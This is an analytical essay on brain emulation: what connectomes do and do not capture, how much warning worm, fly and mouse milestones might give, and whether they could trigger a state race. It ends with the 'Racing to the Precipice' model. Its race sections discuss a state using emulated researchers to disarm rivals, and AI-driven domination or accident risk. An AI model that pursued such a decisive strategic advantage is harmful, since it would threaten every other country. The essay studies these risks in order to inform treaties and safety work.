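# Connectome milestones and the prospect of a state race for brain emulation

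## What brain emulation needs and what a connectome shows

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer model reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to do what that brain does. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which followed a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the standard outline of how to do this. One would scan a single brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software, and run the software on hardware big enough to hold it. Nobody is close to doing this for a person. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, described human emulation as probably a few decades away, and reported estimates of three to eight years for a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish.

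A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system, which are its signalling cells, and the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Connectomes are the part of brain emulation research that outsiders can most easily follow. Biologists published the first one, of a nematode worm about a millimetre long, in 1986. Others have since mapped the adult fruit fly and a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and there are plans to map a whole mouse brain.

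### Why a state might want emulation first

A human emulation would be software, which is easy to copy. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) starts from the expectation that emulations could replace human labour in almost every economic niche. A government with a working emulation of one first-rate cryptographer could run a thousand copies of her as soon as it had a thousand machines, while a rival would still be recruiting and training people one at a time.

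Emulation is also attractive because of its potential speed. Unlike a person, a mind that runs on a computer can move to faster hardware, as Sotala points out in a paper on the advantages of digital minds. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected cheap, fast replication to bring a sharp transition to a world dominated by "uploads", an older word for emulations, with falling wages and rising total wealth. A government that believed even half of this would want to develop emulation before its rivals.

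Sandberg and Bostrom thought that if computing power were scarce, early emulations would probably run slower than the brains they copied, so the speed advantage might come late. In Hanson's scenario, emulation arrives before human-level artificial intelligence. If AI comes first, some of the economic reason for emulation disappears, as Sandberg and Bostrom noted.

### Scanning, modelling and compute

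Emulation needs three technologies, one of which is scanning. Researchers chemically fix a dead brain and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, which destroys it. They image the slices with an electron microscope, and software traces each neuron from one slice to the next. People then check and correct the traced shapes, a step called proofreading.

A scan must be fine enough to trace the thinnest axons (a neuron's outgoing fibres), which measure about 50 nanometres across. The Oxford workshop concluded that this would require a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that imaging a mouse brain at 10 nanometres in every direction would produce about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of data, and a human brain more than two thousand times as much. The price per neuron has fallen from about $16,500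 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same project, forecasts that the price will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030.

Modelling means writing equations for how each kind of neuron and synapse responds to its inputs, then fitting the unknown numbers to recordings from living animals. The simplest equations treat a neuron as adding up its inputs and firing when the total reaches a threshold. More detailed ones describe the flow of ions through the cell membrane, and the most detailed could describe single molecules. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, answers clustered in the middle of that range, between networks of spiking neurons and models that also include the chemistry inside each part of each cell.

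It is an open question whether any such stopping point exists. Sandberg and Bostrom call the property "scale separation". One can predict a laser beam without following every atom, but predicting the large swirls in a turbulent fluid requires computing the small ones too. Whole brain emulation may be infeasible if brains resemble turbulence in this respect. If they resemble the laser, modellers need only the parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another. They would not have to understand how the whole produces thought, so emulation could in principle precede any theory of the mind.

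Emulation hardware is a large parallel machine that holds the state of every modelled part in memory and updates all of them thousands of times per simulated second. A model might divide the human brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments. With about a thousand operations per compartment at each step, and ten thousand steps a second, it would need 10²² operations a second to run in real time. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10¹⁸ for a plain spiking network and 10²⁵ for a model that includes cell chemistry, so the choice of detail changes the compute required by a factor of ten million.

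They also estimated when a buyer could afford the 10²² machine. A buyer with $1 million could do so in 2033 if supercomputer trends held, or in 2068 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. A "Manhattan project" with $1 billion could do so 11 years sooner in the first case and 19 in the second. Each date deserves little weight because it is an extrapolation from 2008, but together they show how much a state could speed up emulation by spending more if hardware were the only obstacle.

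*State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main current barrier to brain emulation, ahead of both hardware and algorithms. Where hardware is a limit, Zanichelli and colleagues find that the constraints are memory and the links between processors. One current top-end chip can do the arithmetic for a simplified mouse brain, about 10¹⁴ operations a second, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, and the model needs one to two terabytes.

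### What a connectome leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect, and where. It says much less about what passes between them.

A modeller has to know each synapse's strength, meaning how large a response it produces, and its sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Electron microscope images give some indication of sign. In the cortex, synapses with a thick band of protein on the receiving side mostly excite, and those with a thin band mostly inhibit. Strength is harder to judge from the images. Sandberg and Bostrom cite "silent" synapses, which look the same as working synapses but lack one of their receptors and can be switched on by stimulation.

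Two neurons of the same shape may also respond differently to the same input, because their membranes carry different ion channels, the pores through which current flows. For one much-studied class of cortical cell, some experimenters found that shape predicted firing pattern and others found that it did not. Modellers cannot rely on rough guesses about the channels. Different mixtures can produce the same activity, but the mixtures that work form narrow, separate groups, and a model that falls between them performs badly.

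Some signals bypass the wiring. Neuromodulators are chemicals that alter how neurons respond, and they can drift well beyond the synapse that released them. Simulations suggest that dopamine from a single release is detectable 20 micrometres away. Biologists knew of more than 200 neuromodulators in 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that a working emulation would need to include some that had not yet been discovered. Electron microscopy records very little of this chemistry, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models still leave it out.

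A connectome also records the brain's wiring at only one moment. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, the small spines that carry many of them can change within hours or days, and the branches of neurons grow and retract over months. A model with fixed wiring might reproduce a habit the animal already had, but it could not acquire a new one. Learning would require the rules by which experience alters the connections, which a single connectome does not contain.

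Some of what scanning misses matters less. Fixing the tissue erases ongoing brain activity, but people have recovered from cold-water near-drowning after their brain activity had stopped, and were still recognisably themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom infer that an emulation could probably do without a record of that activity, though it would lose some recent memory.

Better methods may recover part of the rest. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue until light microscopes can resolve synapses, while preserving labels on particular proteins. They can also record an animal's brain activity before mapping the same brain, though Zanichelli and colleagues describe such paired datasets as exceptionally rare. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, and the physical limits on recording whole mammalian brains are severe.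 Mapping faces no comparable limit, because fixed tissue can be imaged slowly. Researchers will therefore probably produce more mammalian maps whose missing values modellers will have to infer, but no one can yet reliably infer function from structure.

### Maps, simulations and the ladder of animal emulations

The 2008 and 2025 reports both use "simulation" for a model that matches what a system does, and "emulation" for one that does so by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

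Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so even a perfect copy would soon diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done.

A map is neither a simulation nor an emulation, because it does not run. Sandberg and Bostrom say explicitly that a complete scan, even one organised into a full database of parts, does not count as a successful emulation, though they regard it as an important step. Their roadmap has two phases. In the first, researchers develop the methods and find out how much detail is necessary. The second begins once they have an automated pipeline that takes in tissue and produces a running model, and from there they apply it to a ladder of harder cases:

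1. Part of a nervous system, such as a retina.
2. A very simple animal with a fixed set of neurons, such as the nematode.
3. An insect or a snail, with learning. Experimenters could train the animal before the scan and see whether the emulation still gave the trained response.
4. A mouse or a rat.
5. A larger mammal, to see how well individuality, memory and skills survive, and to study safety.
6. A human, able to interact with others.

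The order is not strict, since they allowed that an insect might come before the worm. But each rung requires a working model of the particular brain that was scanned, so a model built from typical data for the species does not qualify, however lifelike its movements. A published fly connectome supplies material for the third rung, but reaching that rung would also require functional validation, which means testing whether the model reproduces the animal's recorded activity or behaviour. The worm still has no full emulation, although its map dates from 1986.

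The rungs are also far apart. The worm's figure below comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, and the others from the Allen Institute.

| Animal | Neurons | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | – |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | about 460 times |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 times |
| Human | 86 billion | about 1,200 times |

Zanichelli and colleagues count 300 neurons in the worm, a difference that does not matter here. Neuron counts understate how much the work grows at some of the steps from one species to the next, because a microscope has to image the brain's whole volume. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but about 10,000 times the volume.

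### Triggers, warnings and lead time

In this report, a milestone is a published result that completes a map or a working model of a larger or more complex nervous system than before. It is a trigger if at least one government then starts or sharply expands a programme to achieve emulation first. It is a warning if it gives governments or scientists reason and time to agree on limits before human emulation works. Lead time is the number of years between the milestone and a working human emulation.

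A striking result two years before human emulation might alarm everyone and still not be a warning in this sense, because two years is very little time to negotiate and verify an agreement. A less striking result thirty years ahead would leave plenty of time but might give nobody a reason to act. Governments would also have to rely on estimates of the lead time, since nobody can know it in advance.

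If a laboratory published a validated emulation of a mouse, the same paper might lead one defence ministry to start a crash programme and scientists elsewhere to call for a moratorium on work on human emulation. Both responses could be under way within months, and each might affect the other. For example, the crash programme could make the moratorium look urgent or hopeless.

The public sequence of brain maps, from worm to fly to mouse, might push governments into a sudden race to emulate a human brain, or it might give them enough notice to agree on limits first. Emulation could also arrive abruptly, no matter how visible the maps had been.

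## How much warning the milestones could give

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the amount of warning depends mainly on whether scanning, computing power or modelling matures last. He expects working emulations of animals to appear before a human one if scanning or computing power comes last, but if modelling does, the first human emulation might have no working predecessors.

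### Bostrom's argument from the last technology to mature

Bostrom argues that once researchers can automatically turn small pieces of brain tissue into working models, the remaining problem is one of scale. After the first animal emulation, each further step would mostly mean emulating a larger brain. A laboratory that had emulated a mouse would need more microscopes and a bigger computer to emulate a monkey, but few new ideas. Outsiders could follow its progress and estimate when it would emulate a human brain.

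All of this assumes that the neuron models already work. Bostrom also describes the opposite case, in which laboratories have plenty of scans and fast computers but cannot get their neuron models to work. The simulated brain does nothing useful, like a brain during a grand mal seizure. Then somebody fixes the last fault, and the same system becomes coherent and awake. No series of ever larger animal emulations would have come first, presumably because the same fault had spoiled those too. This could happen even if all the research were done in the open. Just before succeeding, the researchers themselves might not know how many faults remained or how long they would take to fix.

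Cryptography offers a small example of difficulty that outsiders misjudge. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, described a cipher called Nimbus. Its designer believed that breaking it would take as much work as trying all 2¹²⁸ possible keys, but less than a year after publication a cryptanalyst broke it in about 2¹⁰ steps. Nobody could have predicted that from the speed of computers. The participant added that ciphers that have survived for a long time are rarely broken this way. A modelling problem that has resisted decades of work may likewise be less likely to be solved suddenly.

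Elsewhere in the chapter, Bostrom softens the abrupt scenario. He expects the first human emulation to be a poor one, because things usually work badly before they work well. It might be a distorted copy that has some non-human dispositions but can do most of the original person's intellectual work, or it might be more like an infant, without the adult's skills and memories but able to learn. Either would alert the world before a faithful copy existed. But a distorted emulation that could do a cryptographer's job would already give a government most of what it might want from an emulation, so the alert would come too late to be a warning in the sense used here.

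Bostrom still thinks that emulation is more likely than AI to give clear signs in advance, because it depends more on concrete technologies that people can observe. He was confident that emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years, or until about 2029, because several of the necessary tools did not yet exist. He was less sure about AI, because he thought somebody could in principle write a self-improving program on an ordinary personal computer, though he considered this unlikely in the near future.

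The comparison is weaker than it was in 2014, because the strongest AI systems have since come out of enormous data centres, which are also easy to observe. The claim about emulation does not depend on the comparison, because a serious project would need rooms full of electron microscopes and a very large computer. But these are signs of progress in scanning and compute, the two technologies that would give good warning anyway. They would tell an observer little about whether the neuron models were any good.

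### From mouse to human in doublings

Suppose modelling is solved and a laboratory has just emulated a mouse. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so scanning and computing capacity would have to double just over ten times. That would take about ten years if capacity doubles every year, or about three and a half years if it doubles every four months.

Size can also be measured by the amount of imaging data instead of the number of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a human brain would produce more than two thousand times as much data as imaging a mouse brain, which implies at least 11 doublings. The table also includes a slower pace that Bostrom gives for ordinary computers, a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, or a doubling about every two years.

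| Time for capacity to double | Gap if measured by neurons | Gap if measured by image data |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 21 years | 22 years |
| One year | 10 years | 11 years |
| Four months | 3.4 years | 3.7 years |

The amount of warning depends heavily on the doubling time and very little on the choice of measure. Past experience does not settle what doubling time to assume. Between the worm map of 1986 and the complete fly map of 2024, the number of neurons in the largest complete map grew about 460 times, or one doubling about every four years. At that pace, the step from mouse to human would take 44 years. But the forecast that the cost of mapping a neuron will fall from $100 to $1 by 2030 implies that the cost will halve about every nine months.

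The calculation also assumes a steady budget. A buyer who spends a thousand times more gets about ten doublings at once, which is nearly the whole distance from mouse to human. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom's "Manhattan project" could afford its computer so much sooner than a smaller buyer. Scanning would be harder to speed up with money, but at $1 per neuron a human map would cost $86 billion, which a large state could afford. A government could therefore shorten the lead time after a mouse emulation considerably, though none may choose to.

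None of this arithmetic helps if modelling is the obstacle. To see why, suppose that scanning and compute reach the scale of a mouse brain in 2040 and of a human brain in 2050. These dates are invented to make the sums easy. Suppose also that the same neuron models serve for both species. Each emulation then arrives when the models work or when the capacity is there, whichever is later. If *M* is the year in which the models start to work, the lead time from mouse to human is

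max(*M*, 2050) − max(*M*, 2040).

| Models work in | Mouse emulation | Human emulation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 10 years |
| 2043 | 2043 | 2050 | 7 years |
| 2048 | 2048 | 2050 | 2 years |
| 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | none |
| 2060 | 2060 | 2060 | none |

The ten-year estimate holds only in the top row. If neuron models do not work until 2060, laboratories will by then have had enough capacity for a human brain for a decade, and how fast that capacity doubled will no longer matter. Progress toward a working neuron model has no comparable growth rate from which to estimate the time remaining.

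The assumption that one set of models works for both species is optimistic. Human neurons might need further work after the mouse succeeds, which would restore some lead time. The bottom rows also apply only if someone has scanned a human brain before any animal model works. If funders refuse to pay for a human scan until a mouse emulation has passed its tests, scanning will be the last step, and the mouse result will give as many years of warning as the scan takes. A large human scanning project that began before there were working animal models would be a bad sign, because it would remove that delay.

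A complete map of a mouse brain with no matching emulation would show that scanning is ahead of modelling, as it already is for the nematode. By the same reasoning, each such map makes scanning a little less likely to finish last, and so makes the abrupt case a little more likely.

### Could all three mature together?

Human emulation requires all three technologies, but it does not follow that they will cross their thresholds at about the same time. Hanson describes this requirement in *The Age of Em*, and a review of the book in Reason, an American magazine, reported that human emulation will be possible once all three are available, later this century.

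If each technology matures in a random year of the same forty-year period, independently of the others, the chance that all three mature within five years of one another is about 4 per cent. On average, the last matures ten years after the second. The forty-year figure is arbitrary, but over any long period the three are unlikely to mature close together unless something links their timing.

Progress toward the thresholds is linked in some ways. Faster computers help with both tracing neurons through images and running the finished model, and a large rise in funding could speed up everything at once. More importantly, how far each technology has to advance depends on the others. Bostrom points out that a laboratory with poor scanners and weak computers would need a lot of theory to work out which details of the brain it could leave out. A laboratory with excellent scanners and vast computers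 could copy the details without understanding them. In the extreme and wholly impractical case, it could simulate the brain's elementary particles and use no biology at all.

A discovery about modelling can therefore change the compute threshold suddenly. Suppose a laboratory showed that a human model needed only plain spiking neurons, rather than neurons divided into small compartments. On Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, the requirement would fall by a factor of ten thousand, or 13.3 doublings, and a government that had been counting on thirteen more years of hardware progress would lose all of that time. If a model instead turned out to need the cell chemistry as well as the compartments, the requirement would rise by ten doublings.

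Emulation would be no more predictable even if models, scans and computers were all ready for a human brain in the same year. The 2050 row of the table shows this case, and the lead time is still zero. A mouse emulation gives warning only if the models work while scanning or compute is still too limited for a human brain.

### Hanson on costs, rivals and the order of arrival

In "Emulations Go Foom" (2008), an essay from his online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson expects much of the warning to come from investors, who would estimate their chances of building an emulation for a given budget by a given date. A trillion-dollar project with a 1 per cent chance of success might be worth its cost to society, but he doubts that anyone able to direct that much money would believe in it. If the cost were below a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Few investors put up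 with ten years of losses, so most groups would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from those failures what to avoid.

Eventually one group would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson thinks the nearest rival would be not much more than a year behind, because he cannot imagine many different ways to do it and news of a success would attract enormous investment. The first emulation might be too expensive to replace many workers. Its makers would then look for shortcuts, and he expects them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude quite easily before progress slowed. Society would have at least some time to react between the first demonstration and mass use.

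The story in "Emulations Go Foom" works much better in some cases than in others, depending on which technology arrives last, a distinction the paper does not make. If computing power is last, investors can plot falling hardware costs, and the first emulation will be barely affordable, so there will be a real gap between the demonstration and cheap copies. If scanning is last, investors can still price the microscopes, but computers may already be cheap enough to run many copies of the first scan when it is finished. If modelling is last, investors have little basis for estimating their chances, and spare scans and computers may both already exist when the first emulation succeeds.

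Hanson's blog post "Bad Emulation Advance" discusses the order in which the technologies mature. *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, a forum post about whether to fund a project to simulate the nematode, summarises his advice as promoting research on cell modelling, ideally at the expense of research on faster hardware. One would recommend this to make hardware the last technology to mature. Hanson's Singularity Summit talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), is about life after the transition, and he deliberately leaves out the surprise at the beginning.

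Shulman's reply in the 2008 debate, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", shows why spare hardware matters after the first success as well as before it. He imagines a project that runs emulations of its own engineers and has them improve the emulation software. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years, let *h* be the project's hardware, and let *e* be the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

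d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*),

where *e* itself rises as the researchers learn more. With little hardware, each improvement adds only a few researchers, and the project may slow down as the easy gains run out. With a great deal of hardware, each improvement adds a great many, and they find the next improvement sooner. If modelling matures last, *h* is likely to be large on the first day, so the world would get little notice beforehand and less time to react afterwards.

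Hanson objected that a lead in making emulations might not bring a lead in making cheaper ones, and that other people with money could invest in research too. Shulman replied that the first project could turn money into skilled research far more cheaply than rivals who had to hire humans, as long as it kept its methods secret.

Bostrom and Hanson agree that warning is better when the models are ready early, but Bostrom looks for that warning in working emulations of animals, while Hanson looks for it in falling costs and failed attempts. Hanson's kind of warning is weaker, since a string of bankrupt projects is as good a reason to dismiss emulation as to prepare for it. Hanson advises speeding up modelling, whereas Bostrom worries that a push towards emulation might produce something else first.

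### How brain-inspired AI could end the sequence early

Researchers trying to copy the brain may learn some of its principles along the way, and somebody could build those principles into an AI system before anyone finishes the copy. Such brain-inspired AI need not resemble any particular person or think much like a human. Bostrom regards this spillover as a serious complication for anyone who wants to speed up emulation. If it happened, the series of milestones might end at the mouse, and an estimate of the years from mouse to human would have misled governments about how much time they had.

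How likely this is depends partly on whether emulation can succeed without understanding. In a related discussion in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, one participant thought that emulation could cause an unusually abrupt jump, because its makers would be taking a finished design from biology. He compared it to an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology locked in a nearby store. Better lock-picking tools would produce no nanotechnology until the door opened. Another participant replied that there is a continuum between copying a brain and learning from it. Growing understanding might let researchers run emulations more cheaply, reproduce some features of human thought, or improve other kinds of AI, all before an emulation was cheap enough to replace people generally.

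Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that people would have to understand the brain before they could emulate it. He says the cortex and a few other regions run large-scale learning algorithms, which account for most of human intelligence. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, including the social instincts that morality grows from. Nobody can simulate every subcellular detail, he argues, so anyone emulating a brain has to know which details matter, and that requires ideas about what each region does and how it might work. But anyone who understood the cortex that well could already build a brain-like AI, and somebody probably would.

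He still supports connectomics. A map of the cortex mostly records what the brain has already learned, much as a trained neural network's weights do, and gives only indirect evidence about the learning algorithm. Maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem would help more, since those regions contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and he wants people to understand human social instincts before they can build a mind without them. If complete human connectomes were already stored when researchers worked out the algorithms, emulation might arrive at nearly the same time as brain-like AI, or even a year or two earlier with enough effort and luck.

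Byrnes lists reasons why even that might not be enough, each of which would delay emulation but not brain-like AI. The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip might differ from the way neurons run them, so people building an emulation would have to translate a person's memories into a new format. AI developers could fill a gap in the science with an engineered part, while people building an emulation would have to wait for the missing science. Some memories might also depend on information that the connectome does not record.

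A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further and argues that emulation research is harmful on balance. It calls the intermediate products "partial brain emulations". These could be as small as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, and AI developers could use them long before anyone had emulated a whole brain. The post argues that solving nearly all of the problems of emulation would be very good, since the result would be a person with human values. But it considers solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them bad, and a real programme much more likely to end up in that range.

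The post also considers the possibility that engineers will use machine learning to fill in whatever they cannot measure. This might produce a system that behaves like the original person for thirty seconds and then diverges as its non-human learning rules change it. Training a model to be useful is easier than training it to be human in the right way, so each gap filled like this adds capability but weakens the main reason for thinking an emulation safe.

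The forum post itself concedes that connectomics might be helpful on balance, because mapping does not involve trying to work out the learning algorithm. It adds that a model of the brain's electrical activity alone, with no ability to learn, might be useful and fairly easy to build. An emulation project would also have little left to leak if another laboratory had already discovered the dangerous algorithms.

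In the discussion of the OpenWorm post, one commenter argued that simulating cells would not create a sudden danger. If the models are ready sooner, he said, they will first run on weaker computers, so early work makes the transition more gradual. His argument supports Hanson's order, but another participant pointed out that it does not answer the whole objection, because AI could still become steadily more powerful and no easier to control during a gradual transition.

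Human-level AI might also come from methods that need nothing more from neuroscience. In 2023, Byrnes expected language models to level off before reaching human level. He thought that if they didn't, they would get there so soon that no other research programme would matter. Spillover from emulation would then make little difference, but brain maps would also be a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive.

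The two concerns conflict. Solving the modelling early gives the most warning of human emulation, but modelling is also the work most likely to teach AI developers how brains learn. Collecting the maps first and leaving the algorithms until later, as Byrnes would prefer, reveals less to those developers, but it leads towards the bottom row of the table, where a human map is already in storage when the models start to work. Byrnes suggests that very good secrecy might then keep brain-like AI from following for a few years. The forum post expresses doubt that any project could keep its results secret all the way to a human emulation. If one did, other governments would not see the animal emulations that could have warned them.

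## Whether a visible milestone would start a state race

In November 2008 the economist James Miller predicted in a short essay, "Billion Dollar Bots", that governments would spend trillions of dollars racing to build brain emulations. The essay is a chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the online debate where Hanson and Shulman also wrote about emulation.

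### From one costly emulation to a race

Better hardware can make up for worse software, and vice versa, so Miller expects the first emulation, or "bot" as he calls it, to run inefficient software on an enormous computer. It might need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Somebody would pay for it even at a large loss, because the people who built it would be sure of a place in the history books. If proving that the emulation worked took a thousand hours of computing, Miller estimates that its makers could rent off-peak time on about $3 billion worth of machines for $300 million.

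Nobody would hire an emulation that expensive. But computers were getting cheaper, so everyone would expect cheap emulations eventually, and Miller thought governments would act on that expectation years before emulations changed the economy. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer that everyone slow down and make the technology safe, but each would do better by hurrying, whatever the other did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Miller hoped the American lead would be so large that China would not compete and the United States could go slowly, but he doubted it because of China's growth rate.

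His figures allow a rough estimate of how long the expectation would have to last. If an emulation running at a tenth of human speed needs $3 billion of hardware, one at full speed would need about $30 billion. That price would have to halve nearly 17 times to reach $300,000, which an employer might pay to replace a skilled worker. At one halving every two years, this would take 33 years. If programmers first found shortcuts that cut the cost a thousandfold, about 13 years would remain. A state programme could change a great deal in either period.

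Miller's trigger is a working human emulation, which is the last milestone and leaves no lead time. His argument applies to an earlier milestone only if observers would also conclude from it that cost is the only remaining obstacle. They might reasonably conclude that from a validated mouse emulation, but not from a map of a mouse brain, because nobody would know whether the neuron models would ever work.

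### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that there need not be a race or anything to win. He expanded on this a week later in "Total Tech Wars". He says people can see any new technology as a conflict, because some will gain more from it than others. They can also see any conflict as a total war, in which the other side will stop at nothing and every gain for them is a loss for us. Anyone who believes this will refuse to cooperate and tolerate little dissent at home. This gives the other side good reason to do the same, so the belief becomes self-fulfilling.

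Hanson concedes that emulation is the largest technological disruption he can foresee as more likely than not. He also concedes that a group that made the last modelling breakthrough when computers were already cheap could become enormously rich, and might turn that wealth into a military advantage if it thought it was in a total war. But he sees nothing in emulation itself that requires this. Nuclear weapons are useful only for war, whereas firms and countries would adopt emulated labour for the same reason they adopt any cheaper method of production.

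He also complains that governments have wasted money on many projects to win technological races, and that they overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of coming second. A government that habitually exaggerates the value of being first is more likely to treat a milestone as a trigger, so his complaint is a good reason for governments not to race but little reason to expect that they won't.

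He also argues that a big technological change makes the outcome of a rivalry less certain, which hurts the side that is ahead and helps the side that is behind. A state that expects to lose on present trends may therefore be the keenest to gamble on emulation and start a race. There is some experimental support for this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who lagged in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also responded to their opponent's last move. But the participants were playing a game and did not answer to a government or military, so states may behave differently.

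Yudkowsky answered Hanson that belief decides the outcome only for some technologies. If progress is smooth, no team can dominate, even if they all keep secrets. If it is steeper, the leader can get far ahead, but only if it keeps its results secret. If progress contains cliffs, a single discovery might let one team dominate even after years of sharing. He thought AI had cliffs and nanotechnology was merely steep, but he did not classify emulation in that exchange. If emulation is merely steep, Hanson's warning is useful, because what governments said about a mouse emulation would affect whether a race followed.

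### How much the first project would gain

Shulman's case for a race depends on the compounding lead described in the previous section, which the first project would gain by having its emulated engineers improve their own software. That takes a great deal of hardware. A firm would have to rent it or earn the money for it, but Shulman points out that a government could assign its project a large part of the country's server farms.

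Shulman describes how a state might use such a lead. It would scan a few people chosen for intelligence, relevant expertise and loyalty. It could test the copies exhaustively and reset them to saved versions before their values drifted. Once millions of copies working as researchers had improved themselves, the state might be able to disarm its rivals. Shulman very much doubts that any American or Chinese president who understood this would leave a successful emulation company in private hands.

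The value of the lead depends on how fast the emulations run. At a thousand times human speed, a six-month lead would give each emulated researcher 500 years of working time before the nearest rival had an emulation. Miller imagines the first emulation running at a tenth of human speed, in which case the same lead would give it 18 days.

Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He also thought that information about progress would leak, as it generally has since the invention of farming, and that leaks would keep any lead short. Miller expected a race, but added that a firm with a worse emulation could still raise money to catch up if investors thought it would eventually be profitable. Shulman replied that companies often keep technical secrets for months, and that armed forces have kept some for much longer. He also argued that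 investors would lend only if they expected the borrower to be able and obliged to repay. The argument about investors matters little for a contest between governments, which can fund a project from taxes. Leaks matter more, because the faster the emulations ran, the more they could do in a few months of secrecy.

Shulman wrote that when a winner-take-all technology is in sight, states must either agree on measures such as treaties backed by inspection or trust the motives of whoever is ahead. He preferred treaties, and did not conclude that war was inevitable.

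### Why a treaty would be valuable and hard to check

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) considers software at least as capable as skilled people, and explicitly includes emulations of human brains. The worry is that such software would design its own successors and speed up all technical progress. Shulman and Armstrong later compared a race for such AI with the race for nuclear weapons. Their argument applies to emulation to the extent that emulations could speed up progress in the same way.

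A country slightly behind in military technology can usually still defend itself. For example, its older nuclear weapons can deter an enemy that has better drones. But if the leading country's research suddenly speeds up, a rival only a few months behind may end up many generations of technology behind. Shulman and Armstrong think a lead of that size is much more likely than a one-generation lead to let a country safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals.

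States would gain more from controlling advanced AI than they gain from controlling nuclear weapons. One more nuclear state is dangerous but tolerable, because deterrence is fairly stable and existing nuclear powers protect their allies. But developing advanced AI could by itself expose every country to an accident or to domination by the winner. The country developing it would keep most of the benefit if the project succeeded, while every country would share the damage if it failed.

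Verification, however, would be harder than for nuclear weapons, because a nuclear programme needs rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout every participating country. If a state breaks a nuclear agreement, other governments can punish it once they find out, but a state that secretly completed one of these projects might by then be strong enough to ignore the punishment. AI also has so many peaceful uses that Shulman and Armstrong think an outright ban would require strong evidence of very high risks in the near term.

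Emulation is easier to inspect in one respect, because a project to scan a human brain would be hard to hide. A treaty against human scans would give inspectors something to look for, unlike a treaty against neuron models, which can be developed on ordinary computers for medical research. Any agreement based on inspection would therefore work best if governments made it before anyone had scanned a human brain.

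### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of a race to develop AI, and noted that it could apply to other technologies where being first brings a large advantage. The model assumes the race has already begun, so it cannot show whether a milestone would start one, but it can show how information changes the danger among states already competing.

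Each of *n* teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. In emulation, a team might skimp on safety by putting a distorted emulation to work before testing whether it was sane.

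A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins without a disaster, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choice. In the table, *x* is a team's own capability and Δ is the difference in capability between the top two teams.

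| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Only its own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ·*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if µ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if µ < *e*; otherwise 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ] |

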